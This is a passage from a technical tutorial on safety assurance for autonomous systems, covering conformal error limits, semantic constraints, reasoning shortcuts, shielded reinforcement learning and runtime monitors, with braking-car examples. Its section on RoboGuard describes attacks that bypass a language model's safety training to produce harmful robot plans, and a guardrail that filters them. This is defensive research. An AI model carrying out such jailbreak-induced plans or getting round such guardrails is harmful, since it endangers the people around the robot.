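A change in conditions, or distribution shift, invalidates the guarantee of conformal prediction in the same way. A limit calculated from 999 stops on dry roads has no known probability of holding in snow. Geng and colleagues describe the blurred pictures in their experiment as a distribution shift because the network was trained on clear ones, but they also used runs with blurred pictures to calculate the limits. The experiment therefore shows that the method works in conditions that are new to the network, provided that engineers have already recorded runs in those conditions.

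Changing the controller can also cause a shift. Suppose engineers calculate e from recorded stops and then program the car to subtract it from every reading. The car now brakes earlier and takes pictures from different distances, so its stops are no longer like the recorded ones. Strictly speaking, the engineers have to record new stops with the new controller and check the limit again.

### When errors come together

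The TaxiNet models assume that the network's mistakes in one picture are independent of those in the next, given the aircraft's true position. When the aircraft points right, the network gets its heading wrong in 48% of pictures. With independent errors, the chance of four wrong answers in a row is about 5%. But if a shadow across the taxiway causes the first error, the same shadow appears in the next three pictures, and the chance could be close to 48%.

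The same assumption affects a safeguard in the companion study. A program checks the network's internal values for patterns that usually accompany mistakes, and 82% of the pictures pass. The network's accuracy for the heading is 76% on these pictures, compared with 70% without the check. If a picture fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. In the model, the probability of ten failures in a row is only 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but a dirty lens could make all ten pictures fail.

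For the braking car, 360 bad frames an hour could be scattered or could fill nine entire stops, and a larger margin helps only if they are scattered. Calculating the limit from the largest error in each whole stop accounts for this, but it doesn't help if the stops are too similar. If one car recorded all 999 stops in the same week of good weather, they contain much less information than 999 stops from different cars and seasons. Some designs, such as Perception Simplex, therefore add a separate obstacle detector that doesn't rely on the network.

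### Combining different kinds of evidence

Engineers often have better evidence for some conditions than for others. A sensor's manufacturer may guarantee its accuracy in dry weather but not in rain. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such guarantees with proofs and simulation tests. Engineers write a contract for each component and choose how to support it. A proof that passes the proof checker Lean counts as certain. Simulations give a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds, at a chosen confidence level. Engineers can also assume that a contract holds with a stated probability, for example because they have tested the brakes separately.

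If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

With 99% and 96%, this gives 95%. The result holds even if the two failures have a common cause, because it comes from the union bound. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent.

The main example is an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar's guarantee applies if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's applies if there is no rain or snow. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser readings are both accurate to within a certain error, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because the camera's reading can be the median only if it lies between the other two.

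With this argument, Vin and colleagues proved the distance accurate in the 35% of simulated situations that satisfy both guarantees, so they could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they showed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the manufacturers' guarantees. A second example, a drone flying along a wall in the wind, reached 99.81% instead of 99.61%, which halves the possible failure rate. Writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand took a long time, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes.

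Even the better braking result allows a failure in about one situation in 18, so the example mainly demonstrates the method. Its simulated camera outputs the true distance with a little random noise, without using a neural network. A real network could fail in ways that this noise doesn't imitate, such as failing to detect a lorry for several seconds.

The probabilities apply to the simulator, and the paper leaves the difference between simulation and reality to future work. If real rain disturbs the laser more than simulated rain does, the result for the untested road could be too high, and more hours of simulation would increase confidence in that result without correcting the error.

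## Building semantic constraints into training

Conformal limits and confusion matrices describe a trained network, including its mistakes. Engineers can also use their knowledge of the world during training, in the form of semantic constraints. These are rules about the objects in a scene rather than its pixels, for example that a traffic light doesn't show red and green at once. Engineers can penalize the network for breaking a rule during training, or give it an output layer that can only produce permitted outputs. They can also search for inputs on which the network fails and train it on those.

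Models learn logical rules poorly from ordinary training examples. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 logical requirements to a dataset of 22 driving videos. Each box around a road user or traffic light has labels from a set of 41 that give its type, action and location. Most requirements forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green for the same light. Others list alternatives, for example that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. *ROAD-R* leaves out rules that people break, such as the rule that pedestrians use crossings. The requirements permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

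Six networks trained without the requirements broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions, and all six labelled some traffic lights as both red and green. Contradictory outputs were probably less common than the 90% suggests, because a prediction with no labels breaks the two requirements that certain labels be present, and the average prediction broke about two requirements.

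### A penalty in the loss

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Engineers can add a second term that grows when the outputs break a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derive such a term, the semantic loss. It treats each output as the probability that a label is true and is the negative logarithm of the probability that independently sampled labels satisfy the rule. For a rule α and outputs p₁ to pₙ, it is

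L(α, p) = −log Σₓ Πᵢ qᵢ(x).

The sum covers every combination x of true and false labels that satisfies α, and qᵢ(x) is pᵢ if label i is true in x and 1 − pᵢ if it is false. Engineers multiply this term by a weight w and add it to the ordinary loss.

Suppose that exactly one of the labels red, amber and green must be true, and that the network's outputs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

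- red only: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504
- amber only: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054
- green only: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014

The probability of satisfying the rule is therefore 0.572, and the loss is −ln 0.572, or 0.56. With outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss would fall to 0.04. The loss would be just as low if the 0.98 were for green and the light was red, because the rule doesn't determine which lamp is on.

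Since the semantic loss needs no labels, engineers can also apply it to unlabelled images, where it pushes the network to assign each one to a single class. In an experiment on handwritten digits where only 100 had labels, it raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the digits had labels, it made almost no difference.

Other methods, such as Logic Tensor Networks, use fuzzy logic, which gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic. This is often faster, but formulas with the same meaning can lead to different penalties. In one common version, "and" means multiplication, so joining a statement of degree 0.8 to itself with "and" gives 0.64, and the penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The semantic loss depends only on what a formula means, but it can take a lot of computation. For the ROAD-R requirements, its sum would have 5 million terms.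 Programs therefore compile the rules into a circuit that computes the sum without listing every term, although some rules are hard to compile.

Penalties make violations rarer but don't rule them out. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a network had to find the shortest path through a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths between the two points from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. About 30% of the outputs were still not valid paths, though the task was deliberately hard and the network simple.

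The results on ROAD-R were less encouraging. The best of three fuzzy penalties improved the detection score in 11 of 12 comparisons, but none significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a requirement.

### Layers that exclude violations

A constraint layer turns whatever the network computes into a permitted output. For the traffic light, it can divide each of the three products by their sum, which gives red a probability of 88%, amber 9% and green 2%. All other combinations get a probability of zero, whereas the semantic loss only discourages them.

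Engineers can also correct a network's output without changing the network. Giunchiglia and colleagues did this with a solver, which took about a thousandth of a second per prediction. Changing as few labels as possible lowered the detection scores of all six networks. If the output is 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, removing either label takes one change, so this method may remove the more likely one. The team then weighted the changes, so that changing a label counted more if its output was confident or it had been reliable in the past. This correction never lowered a score. Together with a fuzzy penalty, it raised the best network's score from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100 and eliminated all violations. The gain in accuracy is small because an output can meet all 243 requirements and still be wrong.

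The layer CCN+ works without a solver at runtime. As *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) explains, engineers put the labels in a fixed order, and a program rewrites each rule so that its conclusion comes later in the order than its conditions. The layer can then decide the labels one at a time, but an early choice may leave no permitted value for a later label. Suppose the order is "traffic light", "turning left", "vehicle", and the rules are that anything turning left is a vehicle and that no traffic light is a vehicle. If the layer accepts the first two labels, it can neither accept nor reject the third. The program therefore works out in advance what the rules imply for the earlier labels, in this case that a traffic light cannot turn left. ROAD-R also contains this rule, according to *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous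 Driving* (2024).

Some layers constrain numbers instead of labels. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) gives the formula for one of them, HardNet. If f is the network's list of outputs and the quantities Af must lie between the limits l and u, the layer returns

f + A⁺ [max(0, l − Af) − max(0, Af − u)].

The term in brackets is the amount by which the outputs miss the limits, and A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, spreads the correction over the outputs. Suppose a network estimates that the near end of a lorry is 30 metres away and the far end 28, but lorries must be at least 4 metres long. The estimated length is −2 metres, which is 6 too short, so the layer moves each end by 3 metres, to 27 and 31. As long as the constraints are independent of each other, the result is within the limits for every picture and any values the network has learned. But if the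 near end is really 24 metres away, the corrected estimate of 27 is still 3 metres too far.

These limits cannot express "pass the obstacle on the left or on the right", because they also permit every point between two permitted positions, and some of those points may be inside the obstacle. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025) solve this in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* with a layer that accepts linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" and gives probability only to the permitted region. They tested it on real trajectory data. The layer can keep a predicted path out of obstacles that the constraints describe, but not out of undetected ones.

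A layer also enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. The rule that exactly one lamp is on fails in Britain, where red and amber light up together before green, so the layer would make the correct answer impossible. The rule that traffic lights don't turn left fails when a lorry carrying them turns left. If training only penalises violations, enough labelled examples can outweigh a bad rule.

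Correcting an output can also hide a warning. If a light is red and the network outputs 0.6 for red and 0.9 for green, the correction may remove red. The planner then receives an ordinary green light, without the contradiction that was the only sign of an error. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the car treat such a result as "unknown", which requires a program to check for contradictions before the correction.

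### Retraining on counterexamples

Engineers cannot build the braking car's contract, that the network never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres, into a layer in this way, because checking it requires the true distance, which the layer doesn't have. For such properties, they can look for inputs on which the network fails, add them to the training data with the correct answers, and retrain the network.

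A verifier can supply inputs for training. When it finds that a network violates a property, it typically returns a counterexample, a specific input that causes the violation. Seshia and colleagues suggest using these counterexamples for retraining as well as testing. This is easiest for networks that take only a few numbers as input. A search that can freely change the pixels of a camera image tends to find noise or changes too small for a person to see. These are real weaknesses in the network, but finding them does little to identify which streets are dangerous.

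A more useful search uses a simulator to vary the scene, including the obstacle's distance and colour, the height of the sun and the amount of rain. The simulator places the obstacle, so the correct distance is known. Suppose the search finds that the network reports 46 metres for a dark grey obstacle 40 metres away at dusk, an error three times what the contract allows. The engineers then add similar scenes to the training data, with slightly different distances, greys and light levels, because one new image among 100,000 would hardly change the loss.

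Seshia and colleagues add that generated data has to be realistic as a whole, as well as in each picture. If half the training pictures showed grey obstacles at dusk, the network might report obstacles on empty roads at dusk, and the car would brake unnecessarily.

After retraining, engineers must repeat the whole search, because the new network may fail on pictures that the old one got right. They must also recalculate the error limit e from newly recorded stops. The counterexamples are unsuitable for this because the engineers picked them for being difficult.

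### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Labelling only the correct action and using fixed rules to link objects to actions is less expensive than labelling every object in every picture, but it may not teach a network to identify the objects correctly. Suppose a network has two outputs, "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed layer stops the car if either is true. The training pictures are labelled only "stop" or "go". A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still produces the correct action for every picture.

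In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a network's answers are as good as they can be and follow the rules, but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

This example has 26 shortcuts. There are four possible situations, since the road can be clear or have a pedestrian, a red light, or both. The network must report a clear road correctly, or the car would stop unnecessarily. For each of the other three situations, any of the three reports that stop the car fits the labels. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign reports to situations, only one of which is correct. If we add a third output for green lights and let the car go only when the network reports a green light and nothing else, seven of the eight situations mean "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments fit the labels.

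More data of the same kind doesn't help, since all 27 assignments give the right action in every situation. Marconato and colleagues confirmed this by training networks to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair of digits but labelling only the sums. Depending on the method, 83% to 100% of the most successful networks had learned a shortcut.

Penalties and layers are both affected. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that a probabilistic logic layer trains the network exactly as the semantic loss does.

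The same team tested a layer of this kind on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections and is 100 for a perfect result. The system scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts, even though the layer guaranteed that every output followed the rules.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind of shortcut, in which a network satisfies "if P, then Q" by always answering "not P". Take the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop", with outputs of 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "stop". The probability of breaking the rule is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Training can bring the penalty for this to zero by raising "stop" to 1 or by lowering "pedestrian" to 0. The risk of this shortcut is greatest when most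 of the training images have no labels.

A shortcut does no harm as long as the car only needs the right action and the rules stay the same, but it becomes a problem when engineers reuse the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency. If its network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance drives on when someone is in the road. Shortcuts also make proofs less useful, because a verifier may prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true even though that output responds to red lights.

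### Remedies and what they cost

The small example also shows how much each remedy achieves. The counts assume that the training data covers all four situations and that the network always reports the same thing in the same situation.

| Added to the stop and go labels | Assignments left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | None |
| Reconstructing the picture from the concepts | 6 | A second network, and very difficult for street scenes |
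| An emergency rule, with examples | 4 | Labelled emergency drives |
| Both of these | 2 | Both costs |
| Concept labels for every situation | 1 | Labelling by hand |

Training the network to reconstruct the image from its report discourages it from giving two different situations the same report, because one report cannot reproduce two different images. But the network can still swap the labels for pedestrians and red lights, as long as it does so consistently.

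Under the emergency rule, the car stops only for pedestrians, so also training on this rule prevents the network from confusing them with red lights. The network may still get the red light wrong when a pedestrian is present, but this matters less because the car stops anyway. Training on several tasks can be very effective. In Marconato and colleagues' experiments with a few handwritten digits, one system's concept score was 0 when it learned only sums, 37.6 when it learned only products, and 99.8 when it learned both. Finding a second task that separates the right concepts is difficult.

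Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive and don't always work. On BDD-OIA they raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, particularly those for turning left. When there are many concepts, engineers may also have to label a huge number of combinations, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and get the rest wrong.

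Prototypes need far fewer labels because engineers choose only a few examples of each concept. The network then assigns each new picture to the concept whose examples it most resembles. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports significantly better concepts with this method, including on BDD-OIA. The method assumes that pictures of the same concept are close together in the network's internal representation, which is more plausible for red lights than for "road clear".

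Processing each object separately also helps, and it eliminated the shortcuts in the experiment with sums of digits. In a street scene, however, another detector first has to find the objects, and it makes mistakes too. Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies in the 2025 overview. Four did not remove all the shortcuts on BDD-OIA, and nobody had evaluated the other six on that dataset.

Looking for shortcuts before training takes less work. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a program that checks whether the constraints allow only the intended assignment and, if they don't, adds constraints until they do. Checking only whether two concepts can be swapped is not enough, because the constraints sometimes allow three or more concepts to be exchanged in a cycle (A for B, B for C, C for A) even when they don't allow any two to be swapped.

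After training, engineers can compare several networks that all choose the right actions. If one detects a pedestrian where another detects a red light, the training data didn't determine what these concepts mean. According to the overview, five to ten networks are enough in practice, and engineers can spend their labelling budget on the concepts on which the networks differ. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. A single network's confidence is a poor guide, because these systems tend to be very confident even about wrong concepts.

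### Checking a model trained with constraints

Suppose a supplier describes a distance network for the braking car as "trained with constraints". The constraint is that successive readings must fit the car's speed, so at 20 m/s the distance to a stationary obstacle must fall by 2 metres every tenth of a second. Readings of 60, 58 and 56 metres satisfy this constraint even if the true distances are 50, 48 and 46 metres, which means the network overestimates each distance by 10 metres. A controller that subtracts 2 metres from every reading could hit the obstacle at up to 8.9 m/s.

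The buyer should first find out how the constraint entered training. If it was a penalty, someone has to count violations on drives that were not used for training. If a layer enforces the constraint, the final output doesn't need this count, but the guarantee covers only the rules on the supplier's list, and the buyer has to check that those rules are true where the car will drive.

If the network also reports concepts, the buyer needs a test set with concept labels. It should include situations that separate concepts which usually lead to the same action, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light. An average score can hide confusion between concepts, so the buyer should ask for a confusion matrix.

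Zheng and colleagues note that even a proven property of a network provides assurance only if it is connected to a requirement of the whole system. For the braking car, the property that matters is the limit e on overestimates. The buyer still has to test that limit on the road, just as they would for a network trained without constraints.

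## Limiting a learner's actions to those a model shows to be safe

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward after each one. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule for picking an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible. It learns that an action is bad by trying it, so a car that learned to brake this way would first hit obstacles many times.

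A penalty for collisions doesn't prevent these early crashes or guarantee that the finished policy is safe. A shield instead uses a formal model and a specification to work out which actions are safe in the current state, and lets the learner take only those. The calculation doesn't involve the learner, so the same shield works whether the policy is a small table or a large neural network.

### A game against the environment

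Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute shields automatically. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, one to two litres flow in per second, and up to one litre per second may flow out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The learner controls the valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

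Engineers first write an abstraction of the environment, which lists a finite set of states and everything the environment might do in each. It may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do. For a water tank, for example, the abstraction covers the water level and the flows but not the energy consumption.

A program then translates the temporal-logic specification into a state machine that tracks whether the rules still hold and how long the valve has kept its setting. Together with the abstraction, this machine forms a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any water level the abstraction allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller wins if it never breaks the specification, whatever the environment does.

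To find the winning states, the program first removes every state that breaks the specification. It then removes each state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Every remaining state has at least one action that leads only to remaining states, and the shield permits exactly those actions.

In the tank example, the shield enforces two limits that do not appear in the specification. It lets the valve open only if the level is at most 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add six litres. It lets the valve close only if the level is at least four litres, because three seconds without inflow can remove three.

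The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before each choice, or check the choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Checking afterwards also works for a finished controller that nobody can change. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. They also show that a learning algorithm that converges on an optimal policy without a shield still converges with one if the learner can observe the shield's state.

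### What shielded learners achieved

The experiments covered the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. Computing a shield took at most two seconds wherever the paper reports a time. The car learned to drive clockwise around a block, and its shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.

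These results show how shields perform when their information is correct. The grid-world abstractions were exact, and the Seaquest shield received the depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the learner received only the screen image.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main weakness of their approach is that someone has to supply a model that specifies, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe and when. They consider this unavoidable, because without a model the shield would have no basis for blocking actions before the first accident.

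A wrong abstraction can also cause the shield to stop blocking unsafe actions. The controller only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, so any departure from it counts as a win for the controller in the game. If the tank's inflow ever reached three litres per second, the shield could treat the game as won and permit every action from then on.

### Permitted actions from a proof

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes Justified Speculative Control, which obtains the permitted actions from a proof instead of a search. The method starts from a hybrid program like the one for the braking car. The proof covers every way of choosing among the permitted actions, so a learner can make the choice.

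Suppose the car is 45 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. Accelerating requires 42.8 metres, so the learner may do it. A tenth of a second later, the car has 42.99 metres left and is moving at 20.2 m/s. Accelerating again would require

2.02 + 0.01 + 41.62 = 43.65 metres,

so the shield permits only braking.

At this point the car needs 40.80 metres to stop and has 2.19 metres to spare. Braking leaves this spare distance unchanged, while accelerating for one interval uses 0.14v + 0.014 metres of it. The learner therefore cannot accelerate again until the car has slowed to about 15.5 m/s. If the learner requests acceleration at every step, the car brakes for a second, speeds up once more and then brakes to a stop 4 centimetres from the obstacle. This drive is safe but very uncomfortable. A reward for comfort would teach the learner to brake earlier and more gently, so the shield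 would rarely have to intervene.

The test is a single formula that applies to every speed and distance, so the car doesn't need a table of states. But a person has to find the invariant and may have to help with the proof.

The formula also needs the distance to the obstacle, which a real car has to estimate. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) used a network to locate the dangerous objects in each picture and assumed that the network's error never exceeds a known limit. They trained the network on artificial pictures made from one image of each object and one background. The learner received the whole picture, so it could also use details that the safety check ignored.

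In four simple simulated environments, learners without a shield took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions, while shielded learners took none. In one environment, hitting an obstacle created new rubbish that the learner could collect for more reward. The shield prevented this without any change to the reward. However, the pictures were far simpler than those of a street, where keeping the error within a limit is the hard part.

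### Checking the model as well as the action

The proof is useful only if the car moves as the model predicts. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for deriving two checks from a hybrid program and proving them correct. The first, the controller monitor, compares the chosen action with the program's tests, which for the braking car means evaluating the distance formula. The second, the model monitor, compares successive measurements with the equations of motion. For example, if the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 20.2 m/s, its speed a tenth of a second later should be 19.7 m/s.

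On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the speed would be 19.8 m/s, and the model monitor would detect the difference after a single step. By then the car can no longer stop in time. It needs 51 metres to stop from 20.2 m/s and had 42.99, so it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s even with full braking. The alarm still leaves a few seconds to steer away or warn others. A real speedometer would probably not register a difference of 0.1 m/s, so engineers have to build some tolerance into the model and wait for the deviation to grow.

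When the system's behavior fails the model monitor's check in Justified Speculative Control, the learner stops pursuing its usual goal and tries to learn a way back to states that the model describes. This response is reasonable, but the original safety proof does not cover it.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address another gap, between the verified model and the program that runs on the machine. Their method produces verified executable code, so safety depends only on whether the physical surroundings match the model. They tested the controller and its monitors on ordinary robot hardware.

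### Learning which model is right

If engineers aren't sure how well the brakes work, they can assume the worst and accept longer distances. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) instead starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof. A program can generate these from one original model by changing the model and its proof together, for example to add a disturbance to the motion or to make a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

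The learner may take only actions that are safe in every remaining candidate model. After each step, the model monitors eliminate the candidates that don't fit what happened. The learner stays safe as long as one of the original candidates is accurate, because the monitors never eliminate that one and every action has to be safe in it.

For the braking car, suppose the candidates are brakes that achieve 4, 5 or 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, accelerating requires 53.0, 42.8 or 36.0 metres respectively, so the car has to keep 53 metres at the start. If it brakes for a tenth of a second, its speed falls to 19.6, 19.5 or 19.4 m/s. An exact measurement of 19.5 m/s leaves only the 5 m/s² candidate, and the limit drops to 42.8 metres. The paper includes a version of the algorithm that deliberately favours safe actions for which the candidates predict different results.

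In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor, constant within each episode, changed the effect of every acceleration command. The new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control, and earned more reward.

The method works well for factors that stay the same. If the car rules out the model with weak brakes on a dry road and it then starts to rain, the set no longer contains the accurate model and the guarantee no longer holds. One remedy is to restore the full set from time to time. Fulton and Platzer do this in a second experiment, where a car crosses a junction and then has to avoid a pedestrian, but they do it because the task changes.

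### Bounds that tighten with measurements

For a quantity that can take any value, upper and lower bounds are more practical than a list of candidates. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use such bounds to prove safety in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. The bounds appear in the proof as symbols, so one proof covers any bounds that contain the true value. At runtime, measurements tighten the bounds, and the shield permits more actions. Their first example is a train that has to stop before a fixed point, under the same condition as the braking car.

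Measurements contain noise, so every new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Engineers set the total probability of failure they accept for the shield, and each update uses up part of it. Once none is left, the bounds no longer change.

Suppose that the car measures its deceleration while braking, that the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and that the engineers accept a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. This corresponds to 5.2 standard deviations. The lower bound after n independent measurements with an average of 5 m/s² is then

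5 − 5.2 × 0.5/√n.

After one measurement, the car can rely on a braking deceleration of only 2.4 m/s², so when travelling at 20 m/s it needs 87 metres of clear road ahead before it may accelerate. After a hundred measurements, it can rely on 4.74 m/s² and needs 45 metres, not much more than the 42.8 metres it would need if its braking deceleration were known exactly.

Averaging is harder when the quantity varies from place to place. For a train on a track of unknown slope, a measurement taken 500 metres back contains little information about the slope at the train's current position. Feng and colleagues let the learner choose which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use. The learner chooses without access to the measured values, because it could otherwise pick favourable ones and make the bounds look better than they are. For a similar reason, the shield never reuses a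 measurement in a later control cycle.

The experiment compared learners with no shield, a fixed shield and an adaptive shield. Higher returns are better, and the crash figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
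| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. The fixed shield reduced the return by a third or more in every task, and the adaptive shield recovered more than half of that loss. The robot with the fixed shield never learned to cross the river, because its shield couldn't account for the bridge when the robot found it.

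The adaptive shield increased training time by at most 15%. Of the 32 statements that needed proofs, 27 required almost no human help, and an experienced user of KeYmaera X could prove each of the others in under an hour. But the simulations satisfied the shield's assumptions about motion and noise, so the experiments don't show how it performs when an assumption is false.

### Obstacles that appear on the way

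Sometimes the model is right but the specification changes, for example when a robot discovers a new obstacle. Computing a new shield then takes time, and preparing one in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible. If the robot's view has 400 cells and each may contain an obstacle, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute one shield per cell in advance. At runtime, the program combines the shields for the cells that contain obstacles, keeping only the actions that all of these shields permit. The robot could still reach a place where one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn, so the program also removes actions that could lead to such dead ends.

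To allow for obstacles outside its view, the robot acts as if a fence surrounded everything it can see. Bozga and Sifakis's fictitious vehicles serve the same purpose. If the new shield, based on the next view, has no safe action, the robot keeps using the old one, which is still valid because the obstacles don't move.

The preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the size of the cells. Updating the shield was up to five times faster than computing a new one, but still took from a fraction of a second to several seconds per step. The simulated robot chooses a new action every tenth of a second, so a real one would have to slow down or wait. The robot also got stuck in some runs, and the guarantee doesn't cover moving obstacles such as pedestrians.

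### Filtering the plans of a language model

Robots increasingly take instructions in ordinary language, which a language model turns into a plan. The plan can be unsafe because of a mistake or because a user deliberately bypassed the model's safety training. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), filters unsafe plans in two stages.

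In the first stage, a separate, trusted language model applies general safety rules to the robot's current surroundings and writes the result in temporal logic. If a rule forbids blocking emergency exits and the robot's map shows one at door 3, the specification might be □ ¬(stop at door 3). In the second stage, a synthesis program changes the plan wherever it conflicts with this specification, keeping as much of the user's request as it can.

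In simulations and on a real robot, under attacks designed to produce harmful plans, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to less than 2.5%. Safe plans worked as well as before. The guarantee is weaker than that of a shield whose specification people have written and checked, because the synthesis program enforces whatever the trusted model writes. If that model's formulas leave out the exit, or the map doesn't show it, the robot can block the door with a plan that satisfies every formula.

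### What shields cost

A shield computed by search needs a finite number of states, and dividing a continuous quantity into cells makes the shield more cautious. A shield for the braking car might use distance cells of one metre and speed cells of half a metre per second. It tracks only which cells the car is in, so its calculation must use the worst position within them. In the first tenth of a second of braking from 20 m/s, the car covers 1.975 metres, but the shield subtracts two whole cells. Over the 40 steps of a stop, the rounding adds up to 20 metres, so the shield requires 60 metres for a stop that takes 40.

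Distance cells of 10 centimetres reduce this to 42 metres but require ten times as many states. Speed cells of one metre per second would make the shield useless. One step of braking changes the speed by only half that much, so in the model a braking car could stay in the same speed cell forever and never stop.

Engineers can reduce the number of states by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with the tank's energy consumption. Symbolic proofs don't require dividing the states into cells, but they need an expert, and some systems are too irregular to describe with a short formula. Which approach takes less work depends mostly on whether the dangerous part of the problem has simple physics.

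Finer cells don't help if the caution comes from an assumption in the model, such as that any pedestrian will step off the kerb. The shield also has to replace any action it blocks. Corsi and colleagues choose the safe action closest to the one requested and note that finding the best replacement is still an open problem.

The learner can also come to depend on its shield. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the resulting reward is credited to the learner's original request, training does not discourage that request. The braking car could learn to always request acceleration and rely on the shield to brake. Without the shield, the same policy would accelerate towards an obstacle 45 metres away and hit it at 24 m/s. Penalising unsafe requests helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still make such requests, so the shield has to stay on after training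 with or without penalties. In one of their grid worlds, learners trained with penalties also ended up taking a longer route than necessary.

This dependence undermines the argument that two imperfect components can together reach a very low failure rate, because that argument assumes the first rarely needs the second. If a learner makes a dangerous request at every stop, it relies on the shield every time, and the system is only as safe as the shield. Engineers can look for this by counting how often the shield intervenes. If the count doesn't fall during training, the learner has probably not learned to be safe by itself.

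Keeping a shield on can slow a controller down. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the slowdown for five trained controllers that steer a simulated particle around obstacles. The shield prevented all collisions but made the controllers 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of their actions. The paper's solution is to prove in which regions the controller is safe by itself and switch the shield off there.

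## Proving a trained controller safe against the model

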